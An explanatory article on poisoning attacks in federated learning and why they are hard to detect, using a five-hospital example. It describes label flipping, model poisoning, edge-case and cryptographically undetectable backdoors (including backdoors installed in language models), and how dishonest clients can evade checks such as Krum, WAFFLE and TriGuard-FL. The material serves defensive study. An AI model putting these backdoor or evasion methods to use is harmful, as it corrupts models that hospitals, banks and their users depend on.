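# Detecting data poisoning and auditing results in federated learning when the training data cannot be inspected

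## How does federated learning work, and how can a participant poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any party showing its data to the others or to the organiser. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The photos people take and the words they type make good training data, but they are private and often bulky, which are reasons not to copy them to a data centre. Instead, a coordinator called the *server* sends the model to each phone, which improves it a little using the data it holds and returns only the improvement. The server then combines the improvements. A party that holds data and trains on it is called a *client*, and can also be a hospital or a bank.

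In ordinary training, the organiser holds the dataset and can count the labels and throw out whatever looks wrong. In federated learning, nobody outside the client can do that, so it is hard to catch a client that trains on corrupted data or sends back a falsified result. Researchers call both of these poisoning. How much harm poisoning can do depends on what the client sends and what the server does with it.

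### One round of training

Training runs in *rounds*, often thousands of them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the server selects clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends each client the current model, a list of numbers called parameters (about 200,000 and 1.7 million in the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues used). Each client trains the model on its own data. The server collects and averages the results. Finally, it applies the average to the shared model, which it sends out in the next round.

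Local training is ordinary gradient descent. The client takes a batch $b$ of its examples, computes how the model's error $\ell$ changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. After some number of steps, client $k$ has its own version of the model, $w^k$. The difference between that version and the one it received, $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$, is its *update*. The server combines the updates by a rule that McMahan and colleagues named Federated Averaging:

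$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight.

Suppose five hospitals train a classifier that sorts chest scans into "tumour" and "clear". They hold 10,000 labelled scans between them, 2,000 of those at Hospital E, so Hospital E's update has a weight of 0.2 in the average. Hospital E sends the server a list of parameter changes and the figure 2,000, but no scans or labels. The server also cannot verify the figure, because counting the scans would require access to them.

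If every client takes exactly one step on all its data, averaging their updates gives the same result as taking one step on the pooled dataset. With several local steps the equivalence is only approximate, but the extra steps make the method practical by reducing communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a one-step version. They also found that clients should start from the same model. The average of two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but better than either network alone when they had started from the same ones.

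Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates and never Hospital E's own.

### Phones and hospitals

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings, which give an attacker quite different openings.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | phones and similar devices, up to about ten billion | organisations, typically 2 to 100 |
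| Available at any time | a fraction of them | almost all |
| Identity | the server cannot address a particular client | each client has a name or identity |
| Participation | usually once per training task | potentially every round |
| Failures | 5% or more of a round's clients drop out | few |

Google's Gboard keyboard for Android is a cross-device case. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard language models this way by 2023. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average. An attacker with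 one contributing phone would therefore have had about two chances to submit a poisoned update, among 6,500 phones each time.

Google has since changed the design. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed parts of a processor, so the machine's operator still should not be able to inspect the data.

For the cross-silo setting, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of credit rating for small enterprises at WeBank, a Chinese online bank. Payment fraud detection is another common example, though the institutions are not always real. Daly and colleagues cite a fraud-detection system that trains on the data of several banking partners, but the study behind it, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026),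 simulated the financial institutions.

Hospital E is in a much stronger position to poison the model than a phone is, because it takes part in every round, can adjust its behaviour to what earlier rounds did, and carries a fifth of the weight. Avent and colleagues make the general point that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous effect among organisations.

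### Clients whose data differ

The five hospitals do not have interchangeable patients. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples look like random draws from one common pool, and federated data almost never do. McMahan and colleagues express the condition through the model's error. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error on client $k$'s data, and let

$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

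be the average over everybody's. With IID data each $F_k$ is on average an accurate estimate of $f$. With *non-IID* data it can be an arbitrarily bad one, and a model that suits one hospital may fail at the next.

Avent and colleagues sort the differences into five kinds, which in the hospital example might look like this:

- The inputs differ, because one hospital has an older scanner with grainier pictures.
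- The mix of labels differs, because a cancer centre sees more tumours than a general hospital.
- The same label looks different. Where a screening programme exists, tumours are small; elsewhere patients arrive late, with large ones.
- The same input gets a different label, because radiologists disagree about borderline shadows.
- The quantity differs, and one hospital has ten times the scans of another.

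Honest disagreement between radiologists can look like mislabelling, and an unusual update from Hospital E may reflect unusual patients rather than an attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs between participants, among the factors that make poisoning worse, because attackers can exploit those differences.

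### Corrupting the data or corrupting the update

Suppose someone at Hospital E swaps the labels on all 2,000 scans. The hospital's software correctly computes a gradient from the wrong labels and returns a harmful update. This is *data poisoning*, and swapping labels, known as label flipping, is one of its simplest forms.

The damage from flipped labels depends on how patients are distributed among the hospitals. If all five hospitals saw the same kinds of patients, about 80% of the pooled labels would be right for any kind of scan. A model that fitted the pool well would give the right answer a probability of about 0.8, so it would be less confident than it should be but would still prefer the correct answer. The damage can be worse when the data are non-IID. If most of the children in the consortium go to Hospital E, most of the labels for children's scans are flipped, and the model learns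 the wrong answer for children while still working for adults.

In *model poisoning*, the client sends whatever numbers it likes and presents them as the result of training. A data poisoner, by contrast, can only send an update that training on some dataset would produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever data the client trains on, but a client that writes its own update can replace that value with 50.

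Plain averaging does not limit how far a participant can move the shared model by altering its update. If Hospital E adds a vector $v$ to its update, the shared model moves by $0.2v$, so a large enough $v$ outweighs the other four hospitals together. Robust aggregation is a family of rules that limit this influence, so that a minority of bad updates can move the result only a little. These rules are usually designed for the worst case, a *Byzantine* client, which may send anything, whether from malice or from a fault.

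Every poisoned dataset ends up as an update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, and a defence that stopped every harmful update would stop both. It is less clear how much weaker data poisoning is. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but in 2019 they knew of no formal statement of this. But data poisoning requires less access. Swapping labels at Hospital E might take only a login to the records system, while falsifying updates requires control of the training software, which on a phone means breaking through the operating system's protections. Zhang and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which both corrupt the data and tamper with the training or the update.

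### What the attacker wants, and how experiments measure it

An *untargeted attack* is meant to make the model worse in general, so that the classifier misreads more scans of every kind at every hospital. A *backdoor* causes an error the attacker has chosen, on inputs the attacker has chosen, and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

Researchers use the word "targeted" differently. Avent and colleagues treat targeted attacks and backdoors as the same thing. Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve "targeted" for attacks on a fixed set or class of inputs, such as making the model label certain patients' scans as clear. In a *semantic* backdoor, the chosen inputs already share a property, such as coming from one manufacturer's scanner. An *artificial* backdoor responds to a trigger that the attacker adds, such as a small mark in the corner of the image.

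Experiments keep score with two numbers. *Accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and the effect of an untargeted attack is the fall in accuracy against a run without the attack. For backdoors the number that matters is the *attack success rate*:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{chosen inputs on which the model makes the chosen error}}{\text{all chosen inputs tested}}$$

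A backdoor can score 100% on this measure and leave accuracy unchanged, because accuracy is an average over a test set that contains few or none of the chosen inputs. If 20 of 10,000 test scans came from the affected scanner and the model got all 20 wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the trigger is a mark that only the attacker knows, no test scan carries it, and accuracy may not change at all. Avent and colleagues warn that measuring accuracy separately at each client may not help either.

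Only someone who knows the attacker's chosen inputs can compute the attack success rate. Researchers can report it for published defences because they planted the backdoor themselves, but the organiser of a real consortium does not know the inputs and so cannot compute it.

Accuracy is easier to obtain, but a provider needs a baseline to compare it with. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, federated training on FEMNIST, a handwriting-recognition benchmark, reaches about 85% accuracy without an attack and between 78% and 82% under an untargeted one. A provider who had only trained with the attacker present would assume 82% was the best accuracy possible on the task.

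### Errors that nobody intended

Training data can also be corrupted without an attacker. Avent and colleagues list bugs in the software that prepares the data, users who accidentally mark a recommendation as irrelevant, and upscaled pictures from low-resolution cameras. They regard such corruption as a mild form of poisoning, generally less damaging than an attack but potentially more common. An engineer in a data centre would notice a fault such as inverted pixels after opening a few pictures, but this check is impossible in federated learning because the server does not have the pictures.

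If a faulty import script at Hospital E had swapped the codes for "tumour" and "clear", the hospital would have the same dataset that the saboteur produced and would send the same update. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that untargeted attacks in general are no different from arbitrary system failures for the purpose of detection. A detection method may therefore correctly flag Hospital E's updates as harmful without showing whether anyone intended the harm.

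## Why is poisoning harder to find when nobody can look at the data?

Suppose the five hospitals had copied all 10,000 scans to one machine, and doctors then noticed that the classifier missed tumours in children. An investigator could ask a radiologist to reread a few hundred of the children's scans. She could search for records that look unlike the rest, and for duplicates, which give one patient extra weight. She could look up which hospital supplied any suspicious label, when, and through which import script. She could then remove the suspicious records, retrain the model and see whether the error went away.

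Most of this depends on having the data in one place:

| Check | Data in one place | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading labels | the investigator samples any records she likes | only the client can do it |
| Finding outliers and duplicates | she compares every record with every other | the server compares updates, not records |
| Tracing a record to its source | she follows the import logs | the trail ends at the client |
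| Retraining without it | she drops single records | the server drops a whole client, good data included |

The AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority, divides quality control into two stages. Organisations first assess each source on criteria such as completeness and credibility, then check the combined dataset for consistency between records. Federated learning removes the second stage. Hospital E can still do the first on its own scans, but the other participants have to trust that it did.

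Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies on the security of medical AI. *Veneno digital*, their newspaper article about the review, says that 100 to 500 manipulated images among millions can make a diagnostic system fail for a chosen group of patients. Noticing this would require comparing thousands of patients across hospitals, which privacy law restricts.

Having the data does not guarantee success either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered pictures were still correctly labelled "cat", yet the trained model became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. The paper argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger such as the hat cannot be told apart from an ordinary feature. Existing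 defences assume, for instance, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector works against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Detectors built for particular attacks can still work, and an investigator who has the data can inspect the examples they flag.

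### Different data can give the same update

Take a model with a single parameter $w$. Every record has the input 1 and a label $y$, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$. The gradient for one record is $w - y$, so a client's average gradient is

$$g = w - \bar{y}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of its records with a positive label. Training starts at $w = 0$. An honest client with one positive label in four sends $-0.25$. Another client has three true positives in four, but has flipped two of them to zero, and it also sends $-0.25$. Without the flips it would have sent $-0.75$.

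Watching for longer does not help, because both clients send $w - 0.25$ at any later value of $w$. The flips have made the two training files identical, so someone who read only the second file would not notice anything wrong either. She would have to check each label against the original scan or the patient's notes.

In a model with a million parameters, the gradient has a million entries and carries much more information about the data, but it is still an average over records. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a model owner who wants to claim that it never trained on a certain person's data. They drew random batches of other records and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. On standard models and datasets, they could replace the records and still get nearly the same update at each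 step, which they call forging, so an update doesn't prove which data produced it.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a reason to think forging is harder than this suggests. Under any reasonable data distribution, the batches that reproduce a given gradient are vanishingly rare, so a forger has to use very atypical records, which an auditor could find with statistical tests. But those tests require the batches, which a federated server does not have. Hospital E also has an easier task than the forger, because it only needs to send an update that an honest hospital might have sent, rather than reproduce a particular one.

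### Honest clients can look like attackers

Some poisoned updates stand out, but so do some honest ones. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Attack of the Tails*, using a simulation with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that includes aeroplanes but none from Southwest Airlines. They divided pictures of Southwest planes between an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest clients. The server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. Krum never chose an update from any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, occasionally did, but only when more than one of these honest clients took part in the same round.

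In a second test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, so the finished model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client but also learned the backdoor. A defence like Krum could similarly exclude a hospital that treats most of the consortium's children.

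The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reports in *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. The unit had run a prize competition for privacy-preserving federated learning with US partners, but it mostly left this problem out because the data were independent and identically distributed (IID), clean and free of poison. Success in the competition is therefore weak evidence that a system could tell the two kinds of participant apart.

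It can be unclear whether a high or a low score on a quality measure should cause concern. The AEPD describes a measure based on how far a client's training moves the model's parameters. Some researchers read a large movement as a sign of good data when the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), while others find that the opposite may hold when they are not.

### The clients change from round to round

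In cross-device training the server draws a new group of phones each round, so the average update changes even if nobody attacks. Suppose half of the honest clients in the one-parameter example would send $-0.25$ and half $-0.75$, and the server averages ten of them. The average will be around $-0.5$, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 due only to which clients the server drew. If one client flips labels and sends $-0.25$ instead of $-0.75$, the average moves by 0.05, which is less than the ordinary variation.

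Tracking individual clients over time would help, but a phone typically contributes only once or twice. Attackers may also be absent from most rounds. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, 30 of 3,383 clients took part in each round. If 0.5% of the clients were malicious, only about one round in seven would include any of them. In their experiments, attacking less often slowed the backdoor, but it still took hold if training ran long enough.

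This difficulty mostly disappears when the same five hospitals take part in every round, because the server can compare each hospital's updates with its earlier ones. The comparison helps if Hospital E starts flipping labels halfway through training, but not if it flipped them before the first round.

### There may be no accuracy to compare with

As the FEMNIST example showed, an operator without a baseline can mistake a poisoned model's accuracy for the best achievable. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reliable benchmarks for the operator's own task. On 10,000 test scans, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points, so a five-point loss would be obvious to an operator who knew the right baseline.

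However, the baseline is hard to get. The hospitals could get one by pooling their data and training centrally, but they chose federated learning because they could not pool it. An earlier federated run may have included the same attacker. Published results come from other patients and scanners.

The remaining option is to retrain the model with a suspected participant left out. Five hospitals could do this with five extra runs, each leaving out one hospital, but the results would be hard to interpret. If accuracy rose without Hospital E, its labels might be wrong, or its patients might be unlike those in the test set. If accuracy on children fell, the reason might only be that Hospital E had supplied most of the children's scans. With millions of phones, retraining once for each phone is infeasible.

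Someone also has to supply the test set. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool told the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in an interview that the server does not have the correct answer itself, so a targeted attack can easily mislead it.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

The Southwest planes are an example of what Wang and colleagues call an edge-case backdoor, which targets inputs that are real but rare. They define a *p-edge-case set* as a set of labelled examples in which every input $x$ has probability $P(x) \le p$, for some small $p$ above zero. Few honest clients have such inputs, so honest training rarely corrects the error. The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of these inputs, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

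Wang and colleagues also prove three results about backdoors in general. Theorem 1 starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a finished model gets them wrong. Suppose that changing each of $m$ rare inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to make the network give the attacker's chosen label. Then there is also a change to the weights $W_l$ of one layer that produces this label on the *unaltered* rare inputs and leaves the output on the ordinary data as it was. The size of that change is at most

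$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho_l}$$

where $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, and is small when some examples produce nearly redundant activations. So a network that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs is also easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights.

The theorem assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), weight matrices of norm at most 1, and activations that are linearly independent across all the examples, ordinary and rare. The last condition is demanding, because the layer needs at least as many units as examples, which means more than 10,000 for the hospitals' scans. The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist, but not that one client can push the average to them or that nobody could detect the change.

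In Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues consider backdoor detection by a defender who has both the finished network $f$ and the correct labelling function $g$, which is much more than a federated server would know. They show that deciding whether $f$ and $g$ ever disagree is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and networks from real training may be easier to check. The proposition also counts every disagreement as a backdoor, including mistakes that nobody planted.

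Proposition 2 assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over $[0,1]^n$ and constructs two functions that differ only in an exponentially small region. For example, one network could always output zero, and another could output zero unless a picture's average brightness is above three quarters. The chance that $n$ random pixels are that bright is at most $e^{-n/8}$, or less than $10^{-42}$ for a picture of 784 pixels. Both networks are flat everywhere else, so a gradient-based search has no slope to follow there. However, real scans are not uniform noise, and the proposition does not show that poisoning a real classifier produces a backdoor like this one.

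### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves stronger results about a more powerful attacker. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. In the *black-box* version of this definition, the algorithm can only query the model, and in the *white-box* version it can also read all the weights.

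Their black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and changes the output if it is. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The theorem does not guarantee that the component stays hidden from someone who reads the weights.

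The white-box theorem covers a much narrower case, a method called Random Fourier Features. It uses a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company replaces these weights with numbers that look random but contain the key, and otherwise follows the algorithm honestly on the client's data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which are also a foundation of post-quantum cryptography, are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. They call the work a proof of concept, and do not show that either backdoor would survive if gradient descent went on to train all of the network's layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition for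 a wider range of models.

The server, not Hospital E, normally chooses the network's architecture and random starting weights, so these theorems fit a dishonest server better than a dishonest client. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning, by contrast, would probably be detectable, because some defences look for statistical traces of poisoned examples. But those defences search the network's internal representations of the training examples, and a federated server does not have those examples.

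*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels, the training that installs it is also a way to learn the attacker's rule for which inputs trigger it. A defender with the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule by repeating the training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule that depended on one secret position could be installed and recovered, but a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could not be installed or recovered.

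Recovering the rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof does not cover a client that writes its own update, and it assumes that the defender already has representative examples with and without the trigger. In the consortium, the poisoned examples would be on Hospital E's disks.

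## What can be checked about data that stay where they are?

Hospital E's scans cannot leave the building, but the hospital can run a program on them and send back the result, such as a count, a statistical summary, or a contribution to a model that produces imitation scans. Most such methods look for ordinary faults. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of faults in deep-learning systems by Humbatova and colleagues, in which bad preprocessing and poor training data were two of the largest classes. Wrongly split text and wrongly encoded pixels were very common. Even the copy of FEMNIST used in the 2019 paper stores its pixel values with the opposite sign to a standard copy of MNIST, a similar set of handwritten digits.

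### Schemas, ranges and statistics

A schema lists the fields that every record must have and the type of value in each. The client's software can compare its records with the schema, check that values are in a plausible range, and report how many records fail. This would catch an export that drops the patient's age, or one that records brightness on a scale up to 65,535 instead of 255. It would miss inverted pixels, because inverted values lie in the same range as the originals.

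Federated statistics can catch some faults that a range check misses. To compute an average, hospital $k$ sends the sum $s_k$ of its values and their number $n_k$, and the server calculates $\sum_k s_k / \sum_k n_k$, which equals the average of the pooled data. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, inverting the pictures changes an average of $m$ to $1-m$, so a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at one hospital would suggest that its pictures are inverted.

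Label counts work less well. Suppose 20% of the scans at every hospital show tumours. If Hospital E swaps all its labels, it will report 80%, but so might a cancer centre with correct labels. Under secure aggregation, the server would see only the consortium's overall share, which would rise from 20% to 32%. If a saboteur relabelled equal numbers of scans in each direction, the share would not change. Detailed tables would reveal more tampering, but they can also expose patients. If Hospital E has only one patient under five, a table of labels by age would reveal that child's diagnosis.

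Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, propose that each participant combine such checks into a signed report. FAIR is an existing set of principles for managing data, which should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR-O adds observability, at three levels:

- Infrastructure covers processor load, storage, the network and whether services are running.
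- Data covers freshness, completeness, origin and changes to the schema.
- Trust covers provenance, audit records and compliance with agreements on how participants may use the data.

Raw data and logs stay with the participant. The others receive scores, a list of missing fields and signals, a timestamp and the signature. Fixed rules produce this evidence, and a small language model on the participant's side can explain it to the operator.

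Ge and Koshizuka built a prototype with two participants on one computer. In the first experiment, the participants exchanged reports about synthetic data catalogues. One entry, on city air quality, had complete FAIR metadata but lacked an endpoint for operational metrics and an identifier for linking records of events, so its infrastructure and trust levels dropped. The second experiment trained a model on records from a semiconductor factory. Ge and Koshizuka altered one participant's 313 records by raising the share of missing values to 14.1%, flipping 16 labels and adding noise. A completeness check would detect the missing values, but the paper does not report that any indicator detected the flipped labels. The scores do not yet affect training. This is a position paper with a demonstration, and it offers no evidence that the reports improve a model.

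### Looking at synthetic examples

A developer has to decide in advance which statistics to collect, and so may miss a fault they did not expect. Engineers with access to the data would look at some examples. Augenstein and colleagues use synthetic examples instead. The developer writes a rule for selecting data, such as "pictures the classifier got wrong". Each client applies the rule to its own data, and the clients jointly train a generative model on the selected data. The developer then looks at examples the model generates.

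A generative model can memorise and reproduce real examples, so they train it under differential privacy. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ only in the data of one user. For every set $R$ of possible trained models, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(d)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in R] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that one user's data can change the result less. To limit this change, the system shortens any update above a fixed length (clipping) and adds random noise to the average.

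The first planted bug joined the first two words in 10% of the sentences used for a phone keyboard's next-word model, so that "i have" became a single word. The experiment used posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, in place of phone data, with 5,000 users taking part in each of 2,000 rounds. The share of words outside the model's 10,000-word vocabulary rose from 6.52% to 7.60%. A developer could tell from this increase that something was wrong, but not what it was.

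Text generated by two models helped to explain the problem. With the bug, the next-word model generated unusually many sentences that began with an unknown word. A second model learned to spell the unknown words letter by letter. Seven of its ten most probable words were pairs of words glued together, whereas without the bug its most probable words were programming terms such as "regex". But when the bug affected only 1% of sentences, none of the top 20 was a glued pair, and the share of unknown words rose only to 6.63%.

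The second bug was in an imagined banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A software update inverted the pictures on half of 3,400 simulated phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained two generative adversarial networks, one on users for whom the app's classifier worked well and one on users for whom it worked badly. In each, a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real data, so the phones trained it and the server trained the generator.

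The two sets of synthetic characters were crude, but they clearly showed that some phones had black and white reversed. After a simulated repair, new generators no longer produced the inversion. However, the fault was easy to isolate. The badly served group had 2,125 users, and if it included all 1,700 affected phones, 80% of the group's phones had the bug.

The privacy results are weaker than the debugging results. The text experiment had $\varepsilon = 9.22$, which allows one person's data to make an outcome about 10,000 times as likely, although such bounds are often loose. In the image simulation, with ten users per round, $\varepsilon$ was about ten million, too large to give a useful guarantee. Augenstein and colleagues calculate that 1,000 users per round from a population of two million would reduce $\varepsilon$ to between 1.48 and 2.38, but they did not run the training at that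 scale.

Five hospitals could not give each hospital this kind of protection. At the noise level usually needed for a good guarantee, the noise added to the average is about

$$\frac{C\sqrt{p}}{n}$$

long, where $C$ is the maximum length of an update, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of clients in the round. For a model with 200,000 parameters, that is about 9% of $C$ with 5,000 phones and about 90 times $C$ with five hospitals. The hospitals could protect individual patients instead, which would take less noise.

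Differential privacy also limits what the method can find. The generator must come out nearly the same with or without any one client, so its output cannot reveal much about a fault that only one client has. Synthetic examples are therefore suited to finding a bug in software that thousands of phones share, but poorly suited to finding a single poisoner. Flipped labels are also a problem because they leave the images unchanged, so a generator of unlabelled scans would produce normal-looking scans.

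### Screening clients before training

A server that wants to know which client has bad data needs a separate summary from each. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, describe a method called WAFFLE that collects one before the first round. The client first finds the main patterns of variation in its pictures, their principal components $v_i$, and combines the top $r$ into one composite picture:

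$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{r}\lambda_j}\, v_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the variation follows pattern $i$. It then describes the composite by its coarse and fine detail, using either a Fourier transform or a wavelet scattering transform, and sends the server only that description.

Blur weakens fine detail and noise adds irregular detail, so both change the description. To train a detector for these changes, the server divides public pictures of a similar type among fictitious clients, corrupts half of those clients' pictures and uses the resulting descriptions as training data. It then excludes any real client that the detector flags. The wavelet version changes less when a picture is slightly distorted, and is harder to turn back into a picture. This difficulty is a weaker protection than differential privacy, because a description can reveal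 something about the data even if nobody can rebuild them from it.

WAFFLE was tested on three datasets of small images, with 40% or 90% of clients corrupted. With 90% corrupted, every client that the wavelet version flagged was corrupted, on all three datasets, but flagging every client would have been right 90% of the time. WAFFLE also did well when attackers blacked out half of each image in small blocks, a corruption unlike the noise and blur it was trained on.

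In a text test with 40 corrupted clients out of 100, WAFFLE again flagged no honest clients. Its F1 score, which both false alarms and misses lower, was 0.73, so it must have found only about 23 of the 40. Accuracy still rose from 38.53% to 42.71%, compared with 44.81% without an attack.

It is less clear what would happen to an honest hospital whose old scanner takes grainy pictures. In these experiments the differences between clients came from the corruption, and Licciardi and colleagues acknowledge that low levels of noise may be natural. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026) uses the same kind of wavelet summary to sort clients into groups, so the summaries also pick up mild differences between clients whose data have nothing wrong with them. The mathematical argument for removing flagged clients does not answer this question either, because it assumes that the server already knows which clients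 are bad and that all good clients' updates have the same average.

The composite picture also does not depend on the labels, so Hospital E would send the same summary if it swapped every label and left the scans unchanged. Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors and model poisoning to future work.

*TriGuard-FL* screens individual examples rather than whole clients. The server sends out a reference, consisting of the average $\mu_g$ and the spread $\Sigma_g$ of the model's internal representations of the clients' data. Each client computes how far the representation $\Phi(x)$ of each of its examples lies from that average, relative to the usual spread:

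$$D(x) = (\Phi(x)-\mu_g)^{\top}\,\Sigma_g^{-1}\,(\Phi(x)-\mu_g)$$

The client discards examples beyond a cut-off and trains on the rest. With its update, it sends noisy versions of its data's average and spread, and a score for how far its data lie from the reference. The server uses the score to correct suspicious updates. *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method that also has clients share noise-masked descriptions of their data and judges the data's value before local training.

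*TriGuard-FL* reports tests on photographs, skin lesions and census records, under three kinds of poisoning. In one test, 5 of 20 organisations flipped the labels on half of their census records. With non-IID data, the model reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 72.6% with plain averaging and 77.8% with the best competing defence. This gain may come from the correction at the server rather than from the filter. The filter's representation depends only on the input, so flipping a label should not move an example further from the reference. The backdoor tests measured accuracy rather than attack success rate, so they do not show whether the backdoor stopped working.

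A filter of this kind can also remove good data, such as a child's scan that lies far from a reference built mostly from adult scans. *TriGuard-FL* reports a "benign retention fidelity" of 0.78 on one set of photographs and defines it as the share of good examples that the filter wrongly discards. The real rate of false alarms is uncertain, because this definition means the filter discarded 78% of the good data, while the name suggests it kept 78%.

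### The client runs the check

The server receives a report about a dataset and a model update, but has no direct way to verify that the update was computed from that dataset. Hospital E could run every check on its correct records and train on relabelled copies. It could also pass a check before the first round and change its data afterwards. Ge and Koshizuka plan to tie their evidence to each round, but the participant would still produce it. A valid signature shows that the report came from someone with the signing key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true.

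The published tests mostly leave out clients that report dishonestly on their data. In the pseudocode for *TriGuard-FL*, a malicious client poisons its data, then filters the poisoned data as instructed and reports its own score. In Licciardi and colleagues' experiments, the attackers corrupt their images, and the detector receives summaries of the corrupted images. These results show how well the methods work when a client has bad data and reports on them honestly.

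Sometimes the server can compare a client's report with its update. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the server can calculate the share of positive labels from the update. That share was 25% for the client that had flipped two labels. If the client had reported the 75% in its clean records, the server could have detected the mismatch, but the client could instead report 25% to match its update. In a large neural network the comparison is only approximate, and under secure aggregation the server cannot make it because it does not see individual updates.

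How much protection the checks still provide depends on what the attacker controls. A faulty import script does not interfere with the checking software, so the checks would run on the corrupted records and report the result accurately. The same is true of a saboteur who has only a login to the records system. If she swapped every label, the label counts might reveal the change, but WAFFLE would not. A check can detect deliberate poisoning when the poisoning changes something the check measures and the poisoner cannot alter the report. An attacker who controls the hospital's software can falsify the result of every check described here.

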